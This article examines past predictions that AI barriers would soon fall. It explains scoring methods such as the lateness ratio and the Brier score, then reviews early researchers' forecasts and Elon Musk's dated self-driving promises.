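# Predictions that a specific AI capability barrier would soon fall, and how they turned out

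## What counts as a prediction and how it is scored

Since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, researchers, and later company executives and commentators, have predicted when machines would manage tasks that the computers of their day could not, such as beating the world chess champion, driving a car with nobody at the wheel or folding laundry. Some of these machines arrived decades later than predicted, and others arrived early. Learning from this record requires deciding which statements count as predictions and how to measure their errors.

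A *capability barrier* is a specific task that AI cannot yet do and that someone has named as a milestone. A *dated prediction* is a statement, made before anyone knows the outcome, that a barrier will fall by a given time. *Resolution* is the decision, by stated criteria or by judgement, on whether the barrier fell by that time. Without a date, a prediction such as "machines will one day write great novels" can never be proved wrong. A prediction that a barrier will still stand on a certain date is just as easy to check as a prediction that it will fall, though collectors of predictions often overlook it.

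### Specification

*Specification* means how precisely a forecaster has stated what would count as success, who will judge it, and the deadline. An invented example of a vague prediction is "Robots will soon be doing our laundry." A precise version would be "By 31 December 2028 a robot will take twenty mixed garments from a dryer and fold them all within fifteen minutes, without human help, in nine attempts out of ten, in front of three judges whom we name today." This version specifies a task, a threshold, a judge and a deadline. Without the threshold, the makers of a laboratory arm that folds one towel in twenty minutes could call it a success when everybody else would call it a failure. Without a named judge, the makers would probably decide for themselves whether the prediction had come true.

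The task also has to make clear whether the forecaster means *capability* (what a system can do in a test or demonstration) or *deployment* (what the public regularly uses). In February 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that by the end of the year a Tesla would be able to collect its owner from a car park and drive all the way to the destination without intervention. According to Fortune (2019), he added that regulators might delay the rollout. His prediction therefore concerned capability, and counting driverless Teslas on public roads would not test it.

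When a forecaster cannot turn an idea into a measurable threshold, a named judge can decide whether the prediction came true. Metaculus, a website on which volunteers forecast future events, once asked whether either of two ventures would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Nobody can measure "fairly convincing", so the question's writers named two people to settle it and three physicists to vote if the two disagreed. Forecasters therefore had to predict the verdict of particular people as well as the physics. This method works only if the judges are still willing and able to rule when the time comes, and it often costs too much to use widely.

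AI terms are hard to define precisely. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people across most tasks). Even "leading lab" took his group some work to define. They settled on any laboratory that, within the past two years, had trained a model using at least a hundredth of the computation of the largest training run to date. That definition works only while there are public records of training runs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, attributes much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive to differing definitions. It also finds that people with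 similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions, so better wording would remove only part of the dispute.

Older forecasts are harder to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, because his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far it could rely on them. He looked for systematic evaluations of large collections of forecasts, found a few with serious flaws, and commissioned a new one. His main conclusion was that past forecasting exercises teach very little, partly because forecasters often worded their predictions too loosely for anyone to judge.

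Some old forecasts were precise enough to score, while others were too vague. A forecaster in 1972 put the carbon dioxide concentration in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be compared with measurements. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Another 1964 forecast was that automation would advance by 2000 from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. The forecast came true before 2000 if chess counts, but failed under a stricter reading.

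Even a precisely worded forecast could be hard to score. In 1980, a forecaster predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000, but the evaluators found population figures only for other years.

### The lateness ratio

The simplest measure, the *lateness ratio*, applies to any prediction with a date. It is the time a barrier took to fall divided by the time the forecaster predicted, both counted from the day of the statement. Suppose someone says in January 2020 that a machine will pass a certain test in two years, and a machine passes it in January 2025. It took five years instead of two, so the ratio is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5. A ratio above 1 means that the barrier fell late and the forecaster was too optimistic, while a ratio below 1 means that it fell early and the forecaster was too pessimistic. The *direction of error* is whether the barrier fell late or early.

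Dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait puts short and long forecasts on one scale. A three-year delay is a bad miss on a two-year forecast, but on a thirty-year forecast it gives a ratio of only 1.1. The scale is lopsided because the ratio has no upper limit but cannot go below zero. Someone who predicts two years for a five-year wait scores 2.5, and someone who predicts five years for a two-year wait scores 0.4. These errors are proportionally equal and opposite, but their average is 1.45, which wrongly suggests a tendency to optimism. Taking the median of a large group of ratios, or averaging their logarithms, avoids this distortion.

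A prediction can also be scored while its barrier still stands. If a forecaster said "two years" in December 2020 and no machine had done the task by December 2026, the ratio is at least 3 and still growing. An analyst who drops such cases because they have no final ratio leaves out the worst misses. With long forecasts made recently, dropping unresolved cases skews the results the other way, because the only twenty-year predictions from 2020 with a final ratio by 2026 are those whose barrier fell early.

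The ratio also depends on reading the date as a best guess. "In 2030" usually is one, but "by 2030" sets an outer limit, so a forecast of a machine by 2030 is correct if the machine arrives in 2027. The study that Muehlhauser commissioned treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In the notes that Open Philanthropy published with the original essay, Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1975 forecast that described the large antennas three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The description was correct, but the study recorded a thirteen-year error because the stations already had the antennas in 1972.

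### Calibration and the Brier score

Predictions that include probabilities can also be scored for *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them occur. A single event provides almost no evidence about calibration, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen about three times in ten.

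The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the measure for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the gaps between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, most people now count only one side, which halves every score.

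A hypothetical technology commentator makes ten predictions, gives each a 90% chance, and sees three come true. The gap between probability and outcome is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for each success and 0.9 for each failure, so the squared gaps are 0.01 and 0.81. They total 3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.81 = 5.70, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.57. A more cautious colleague gives each of the same predictions a 30% chance. Her three successes add 0.49 each and her seven failures 0.09 each, for a total of 2.10 and a score of 0.21. Brier worked through the same case as the colleague's, with a 30% forecast of rain on each of ten days and rain on three of them. He got 0.42 because his scale doubles the scores used here.

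| Probability given to each of the ten predictions | Brier score if three come true |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 0% | 0.30 |

The score in each row of the table is 0.21 plus the squared distance between the stated probability and 30%. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% therefore expects to do worse by stating any other figure. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to shade their real opinions, and he warned that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". The commentator who says 90% also does much worse than someone who says 50% each time.

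The cautious colleague is perfectly calibrated, but she has shown no ability to tell the three successes from the seven failures. Someone who gave 80% to the three and 10% to the seven would have a Brier score of about 0.02. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, which are separate skills.

Real forecasters are seldom as inaccurate as the commentator, but they do make errors. In one series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had given a chance of 80% or more. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts from experts over many years. According to the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 points for longer ones, mostly of three to five years.

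Ten predictions are too few to distinguish a true success rate of 30% from one of 50%. If each event had an even chance, three or fewer would still come true about 17% of the time. The invented record does rule out a rate of 90%. Both calculations assume that the events are independent, but predicted events in AI often are not. One new method can overcome several barriers in the same year, so twenty such predictions may hold little more information than five.

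Scores on different questions are also hard to compare. As Muehlhauser points out, a person can look very well calibrated by giving 50% to tosses of a fair coin. Sempere cites a Brier score of 0.07 for experts who forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead. That score is low, but people who predict no change tend to score well on features that seldom change. He also warns that such people look best just before a rare event. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, a forecaster who says 0% will score better than one who says 2% until the catastrophe happens, which takes fifty years on average, and will then score much worse.

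### Statements without a number

Most public statements about AI include no probability. Muehlhauser found the same in formal forecasting exercises, where authors who expressed doubt usually used words such as "possibly" or "likely". Many writers prefer words because a number would suggest more precision than they have. They also have little incentive to give numbers if nobody checks their forecasts, and Muehlhauser could find no sign that anyone involved in even the best-known long-range studies had checked theirs.

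A phrase about likelihood can mean very different odds to different people. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the colleagues who had approved the wording gave him figures from 20% to 80%. He drew up a table that set "almost certain" at about 93% and reserved "certainty" for 100%. Some colleagues, whom he nicknamed the poets, resisted, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision.

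The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now requires something similar. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines "likely" as 55–80% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what numbers the writers had in mind. The readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average when they saw only the words, and by 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words. A link to a table of the official ranges or a pop-up note brought no comparable gain.

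Forecasts made in the strongest words can still be scored. Musk said of his 2019 forecast that he was "certain" and that it was "not a question mark". *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016) lists the probability ranges that go with common phrases, and "slam dunk or sure thing" covers 0.95 to 1.00. If an event forecast that way doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is between 0.90 and 1.00. "It might happen" covers 0.09 to 0.64, so the penalty could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.41, and the score would mostly reflect the scorer's choice of number. Even "certain" gives only a rough figure, because an executive on a podcast has not agreed to use these ranges and may be expressing determination.

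"Confident" is harder to read as a probability than "certain". ODNI uses "likelihood" for how probable an event is and "confidence" for the quality of the evidence behind the judgement, and analysts may not put a level of each in the same sentence. An analyst can have high confidence that an event has a 30% chance. So "we are confident that we will get there by 2027" gives a date, which allows a lateness ratio, but no probability with which to test calibration.

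### How the choice of predictions distorts the record

A badly chosen set of predictions can lead even a careful scorer to a false conclusion. Suppose that in 2010 a hundred researchers guess when a barrier will fall, five naming each year from 2011 to 2030, and that it falls in 2020. Their middle guess is almost exactly right. But if a collector interested in bold claims keeps only the forecasts of five years or less, 25 remain, all too optimistic, with lateness ratios from 2 to 10. This sample would seem to show that AI forecasters always err on the side of optimism. Short forecasts also have little room for the opposite error, since a barrier expected within a year can fall at most a year early but decades late.

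Publishing tends to favor predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, explains why. Authors tend to state opinions that they think others do not share, and a person who expects human-level AI within ten years has more reason to write a book about it than one who expects it in a hundred. The period a book covers can also exclude later predictions. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a reader will count only their dates.

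Collectors also introduce errors. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, have a bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, which means conversing well enough to be taken for a human. One dataset of predictions included Kurzweil's side and left out Kapor's. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated that the combined effect on the median date for human-level AI was less than a decade. That estimate is very rough and concerns a distant, loosely defined event. For a task that forecasters expect within a few years, a shift of even two or three years could decide whether a group looks optimistic.

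Lists of famous failures leave out the successes. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* contains 44 missed predictions by 30 people, made between 1950 and 2025, and only two were too pessimistic. Because the list includes only misses, it can't show what share of predictions miss. Muehlhauser noticed similar selection in arguments about long-range forecasting, where sceptics list embarrassing failures and believers list forecasts that look prescient in hindsight.

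Famous predictions also tend to be striking rather than representative. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI predictions to their sources and concluded that later writers commonly exaggerate some of the best-known ones. He also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Trends within those groups could easily be mistaken for trends in forecasting generally. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala assembled 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that the experts contradicted one another and that their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or of past predictions that had failed.

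Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid most of this, because their organisers write the questions before anyone knows the answers and record every reply, including "not for fifty years". Examples include the 2016 survey of AI researchers and the AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023) later scored the Metaculus questions in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Survey respondents don't need a surprising thesis to take part, usually answer anonymously, and decide whether to join before seeing most of the questions. Organisers can also check who didn't respond. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

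Even a well-run survey of experts is biased, because people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to enter it, so the field's experts are optimistic partly for reasons unrelated to their expertise. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, this effect is probably stronger among researchers who work specifically on human-level AI. Tournaments draw their forecasters from a wider pool, but their questions must be precise enough to resolve, which favours test scores and prices over looser matters such as whether a robot is useful around the house. Answers also come slowly, and in 2026 Sarma and colleagues still listed the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

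## Forecasts by the first AI researchers, 1957 to the 1980s

Forecasts from the first decades of AI are easier to judge than recent ones because nearly all their deadlines passed long ago. The best known come from Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who had turned to computing, and his collaborator Allen Newell. On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The society's journal printed the talk as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It contains four predictions, each with a ten-year deadline.

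The two men had some reason for optimism. With a colleague, J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in logic by trying promising steps instead of every possible step. Another computer played a fair game of checkers. But Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

### Four ten-year predictions

The chess prediction was that a computer would be "the world's chess champion" within ten years, unless the rules barred computers from competing. It specified a task, a threshold and a deadline, and the chess world already had a way of deciding its champion. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) discusses the match. The win came 39½ years after the talk and almost thirty years after the deadline, for a lateness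 ratio (time taken divided by time predicted) of about 3.9.

Even this wording left room for argument. Later in 1997 Sullivan wrote to a mailing list, in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, that the prediction had "arguably" come true, although the championship itself had not been at stake. Crocker (1997) replied that Deep Blue would probably have lost in the qualifying rounds, because its builders had tuned it to beat one man. He expected the prediction to take a few more years to come true. The dispute makes little difference, because the prediction was already off by thirty years.

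Simon's excuse, given in a June 1994 interview (Stewart 1994, *Omni Interview*), was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. He also said that the feat would take 40 years instead of ten. Forty years from the 1957 talk is 1997, so his revised date was exactly right. By 1994 he had much more to go on, since programs had been beating grandmasters for several years.

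Simon's theorem prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". He did not say who would judge importance, and "discover" could mean finding a proof or thinking up the statement as well. In 1994 he counted this prediction as fulfilled within the ten years, without naming the theorem. The closest match Sullivan could think of in 1997 was the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s that software at Argonne National Laboratory had solved in 1996. The software found the proof, but a human had posed the problem. Sullivan also mentioned the four-colour theorem, on colouring maps, which mathematicians proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. The lateness ratio is 1.9 if the 1976 proof counts and 3.9 for the Robbins problem. A stricter scorer might accept nothing before the AI proofs of 2026, which would make the ratio 6.9. One of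 these, which Scott Aaronson described that October in *The Mathocalypse*, was OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation.

The music prediction was that a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Extracts from the talk in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show that Simon had just told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had assured him the result was "aesthetically interesting". When Stewart pressed him in 1994, Simon said he had played records of the Illinois pieces to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and that they found the music aesthetically interesting. But "interesting" is a lower standard than "considerable aesthetic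 value", and Simon had picked the listeners himself. If "interesting" is enough, the prediction had come true before he made it. Under the original wording, it is hard to say when it came true, if it did, and in 1997 Sullivan was still asking whether anyone knew of even a partial match.

Simon's last prediction was that psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The second option is so loose that a scorer could count almost any theory that describes memory as storage and retrieval. Checking "most" would require counting theories, and Simon admitted in 1994 that people could quibble about the word. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, was still running no simulations of thinking in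 1969, two years after the deadline. In 1965–66 its computer ran for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them spent on debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. If the prediction ever came true, the ratio of actual to predicted time is therefore at least 2.

| Prediction of November 1957 | When it came true | Lateness ratio | Simon's verdict in 1994 |
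|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1997 | 3.9 | Late "by a factor of four" |
| Important new theorem | 1976, 1996 or 2026, depending on the reading | 1.9, 3.9 or 6.9 | True within ten years |
| Music of considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date | None | True within ten years |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Late 1970s at the earliest | At least 2 | True within ten years, apart from "most" |

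Simon thus admitted failure on the one prediction that was precise enough to prove him wrong. Where he had not specified a threshold for success, he decided for himself that he had met it. In an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again in the same position.

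### Machine translation after 1954

Forecasts about translation had begun earlier. On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed them in, and the printer produced lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Hutchins (2004) reports in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that the demonstration used only 250 vocabulary items, six rules and just over sixty sentences, most of them about organic chemistry. The dictionary gave each Russian stem or ending one or two English equivalents and some number codes. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". The program chose between them by checking the code on the ending that followed, and for *ugla* it printed "angle".

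Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be translating in "important functional areas of several languages". He also cautioned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM was more definite, saying that IBM would now design a machine specially for translation and that it should be ready within three to five years (Plumb 1954, in the New York Times).

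In 1964 the American agencies funding machine translation research set up a committee to evaluate it, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing, and concluded that nobody had done this for general scientific writing or would do so in the immediate future. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed human editors, and the edited translations cost more than ordinary human translations and took slightly longer. In a test on physics texts, readers of unedited machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

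The committee also printed some of the 1954 sentences next to the output of four newer systems and noted that the 1954 sentences were easier to read. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the comparison was unfair because the 1954 program handled only sentences its builders had prepared, while the later systems faced ordinary text and two of them were still prototypes. He is right, but the same difference explains why Dostert's forecast failed, because success on prepared sentences is poor evidence that a system can translate ordinary text.

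Nearly thirteen years passed between Dostert's forecast and the ALPAC report, so his ratio is at least 2.6 if he meant five years and at least 4.3 if he meant three. A more lenient reading would count the forecast as fulfilled in 1963, when a European research centre at Ispra in Italy installed the Georgetown system. That would give a ratio of 1.8 for five years, but the system translated Russian into English, and Dostert had spoken of several languages.

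ALPAC's members forecast that quick success was "very unlikely", but gave no date. Hutchins agrees that the poor quality of the translations justified their doubts. Their report also helped the forecast come true, since it ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. He adds that people exaggerate this effect, because the University of Texas kept its project going until 1975 and Georgetown's money had run out in 1963, before the committee met. Still, a forecast of technical progress is partly a guess about how many people will work on the problem. Simon made the same point when he excused his chess forecast.

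### What the founders wrote about general intelligence

Some of the founders also predicted machines with broad, human-like intelligence, not just skill at single tasks like chess and translation. People today most often quote these forecasts as proof that AI researchers always promise too much. Muehlhauser's 2016 study confirms that some of the hype was real and places its peak between 1956 and 1973. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. That range ended in 2004 without such a machine.

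In 1960 Simon wrote his most quoted line, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon was discussing comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does the work at which it is relatively best. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unprogrammed problem-solving, and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. The context shows that Simon did not expect machines to take every job by 1980, but he could still have expected them to be capable of every job, because people can keep a comparative advantage even over machines that do everything better. Taken at its plain meaning, his claim about capability had failed by 1980.

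Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), may never have made the forecast attributed to him. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in Life magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied it at once and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

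Even so, Minsky may not have been cautious in 1970. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

### How misquotation changes a track record

The Life quotation and the 1967 text were both too optimistic, but Minsky's forecasting looks much worse if it is scored on the Life quotation. At the end of 2000, no machine had the general intelligence of an average person. Measured at that point, the Life quotation has a lateness ratio of at least 3.8 if the forecast is taken as eight years, and at least 10 if it is taken as three. The 1967 statement has a ratio of 1.1 if a generation is thirty years.

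Retelling can also remove a hedge. Dostert said that translation "may well be" a fact in some areas, but History of Information's *The First Public Demonstration of Machine Translation Occurs* reports that participants claimed translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years. Other errors make the forecast look more accurate. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* misquotes Simon as predicting that a computer would beat "a grand master". Computers first did that in the late 1980s, which would cut his ratio from 3.9 to about 3.1. Misquotation therefore adds noise as well as bias, though the boldest versions probably spread the most. Participants' memories are also unreliable. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess expert who remembered laughing at the prediction but misdated the talk to 1956.

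### The sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and later in a book. Simon told Stewart that Dreyfus seemed pleased that a ten-year-old had beaten the chess program that Newell and Simon wrote in the 1950s. Soon afterwards, Dreyfus lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. AI researchers enjoyed the story, but it barely weakens his argument. Muehlhauser expected to side with the 1965 report's critics, but after reading it he decided that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer using those methods, and careless readers took him literally. He set no dates, so a lateness ratio can't be calculated for him.

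At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer, with the right program, could read print faster than a person. Pierce, the future chairman of ALPAC, objected that the bet had no date: "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy of Stanford University, another founder of AI, in a friendly game at a conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy remarked that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy. In *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy recalls offering to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. Donald Michie, their host, took half of McCarthy's side. The terms fixed the opponent, the deadline and the stake, and left little to interpret. In August 1978 Levy won the bet by defeating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto by 3½ to 1½ (Chesspedia, *Levy David Neil Lawrence*).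 In December 1989, 21 years after McCarthy's forecast, Levy lost all four games of a match against Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, so McCarthy's ratio is 2.1.

Levy did worse over a longer period. In 1973 he was tempted to speculate that no program would reach his own rank of International Master before the turn of the century, and he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* pairs this with a 1979 interview in which he was certain that a computer would become champion in due course. Machines had passed International Masters by 1989 in playing strength, if not in formal title. That took 16 years, against his forecast of at least 27, a ratio of about 0.6. Others were also too pessimistic about computer chess. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel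 of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Seirawan, a leading grandmaster, expected Kasparov to win easily in 1997.

### A few optimists and almost no probabilities

The prominent optimists Simon, Dostert, Good and McCarthy all predicted dates that were too early. Barriers with a definite threshold took two to four times as long to fall as forecast. But these forecasters were few, they knew one another's work, and their errors had common causes.

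These forecasters did not speak for the whole field. Most early publications on AI gave no timetable. When Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Later researchers grew wary of giving dates. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the same roboticist. He concludes that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. AI researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn one another about what would follow if they promised too much again.

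The calibration of these forecasts can't be measured, because hardly anyone gave a probability. Good came closest in 1965, when he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Levy's bet with McCarthy gives only a bound on each man's estimate. At equal stakes, it made sense for McCarthy if he put the chance of a winning program above 50%, and for Levy if he put it below. McCarthy's estimate could have been 55% or 95%, and because no program won, his Brier penalty would be 0.30 for the first and 0.90 for the second.

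## Company promises about driverless cars

Executives have made dozens of dated predictions about nearly the same barrier in driverless cars, because they kept naming new dates as the old ones passed. Most came from Elon Musk of Tesla. Executives at Google, Ford, General Motors and the ride-hailing company Lyft also named dates, and their errors were mostly much smaller than his.

### What "self-driving" means

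People have used "self-driving" to mean at least three things. It can mean a car that steers and brakes on a highway while the driver watches the road, a taxi with nobody at the wheel inside a mapped area, or a private car that can take its owner anywhere while they sleep. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, separates these on a scale from 0 to 5. A level 1 car controls either its steering or its speed, and a level 2 car controls both, but at both levels the driver has to watch throughout. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and may alert the driver to take over. A level 4 car needs no human within set limits, such as one city in fair weather. A level 5 car has no such limits and can go wherever a human driver could.

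The highway system is level 2, the taxi is level 4 and the car with the sleeping owner is close to level 5. Musk chose the most demanding of these as his test. In October 2014 he spoke of getting into the car, going to sleep and waking up at the destination, and in April 2025 he called the same thing the "acid test". Tesla sells its owners software called Full Self-Driving, whose full name in July 2026 was still Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Drivers must watch the road while they use it, so it is level 2.

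### Musk's dated statements, 2013 to 2026

The table lists 37 dated statements that Musk made in interviews, talks and investor calls. "Missed" means the event had not happened by the deadline. A *robotaxi* is a driverless taxi, and the Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

| Said | What Musk predicted | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Teslas drive 90% of miles themselves | 2016 | Missed |
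| Jun 2014 | Highway on-ramp to exit without touching the controls | Mid-2015 | Missed |
| Oct 2014 | Autopilot can handle 90% of miles, highways "for sure" | 2015 | Partly met: highway Autopilot, October 2015 |
| Oct 2014 | Owner can sleep and wake at the destination | 2023 | Missed |
| Oct 2015 | Technology for full autonomy | 2018 | Missed |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | Late 2017 | Missed |
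| Jan 2016 | Owner can summon a car from across the country | Early 2018 | Missed |
| Jun 2016 | Complete autonomy, plus a year for regulators | 2019 | Missed |
| Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York demonstration without a touch | Dec 2017 | Missed |
| Apr 2017 | California to New York without a touch | Dec 2017 | Missed |
| May 2017 | Driver can sleep at the wheel | 2019 | Missed |
| Feb 2018 | Coast-to-coast drive | Aug 2018 | Missed |
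| Mar 2018 | Self-driving in all modes of driving | Dec 2019 | Missed |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | 2019 | Missed |
| Feb 2019 | Car park to destination without intervention | Dec 2019 | Missed |
| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| Apr 2020 | Working robotaxi functions | Dec 2020 | Missed |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functions of level 5 | Dec 2020 | Missed |
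| Jan 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | Dec 2021 | Missed |
| Apr 2022 | Cameras and neural networks match human drivers | Dec 2022 | Missed |
| Aug 2022 | Wide US release of self-driving | Dec 2022 | Partly met: supervised test version, November 2022 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | Dec 2023 | Missed |
| Jul 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | Dec 2023 | Missed |
| Jul 2023 | Better than a human driver | Dec 2023 | Missed |
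| Jan 2024 | Rival carmakers see that they need Tesla's software | Dec 2024 | Missed |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | Dec 2025 | Missed |
| Oct 2024 | Cybercab in production | 2026 | Met |
| Jan 2025 | Paid unsupervised service in Austin | Jun 2025 | Partly met: an employee rode in each car |
| Apr 2025 | Passengers can sleep in Teslas in many US cities | Dec 2025 | Missed |
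| Apr 2025 | Millions of fully autonomous Teslas | Dec 2026 | Pending |
| Jun 2025 | Austin launch on 22 June; a car drives itself to its buyer on 28 June | Jun 2025 | Met |
| Jul 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | Dec 2025 | Missed |
| Jul 2025 | Unsupervised driving in owners' cars in some areas | Dec 2025 | Missed |
| Jul 2025 | Owners can add their cars to the taxi fleet | Dec 2026 | Pending |
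| Sep 2025 | No safety drivers in robotaxis | Dec 2025 | Missed |
| Jan 2026 | Cybercab production starts | Apr 2026 | Met, at a very slow rate |
| Jan 2026 | Driverless Teslas in dozens of major cities | Dec 2026 | Pending |

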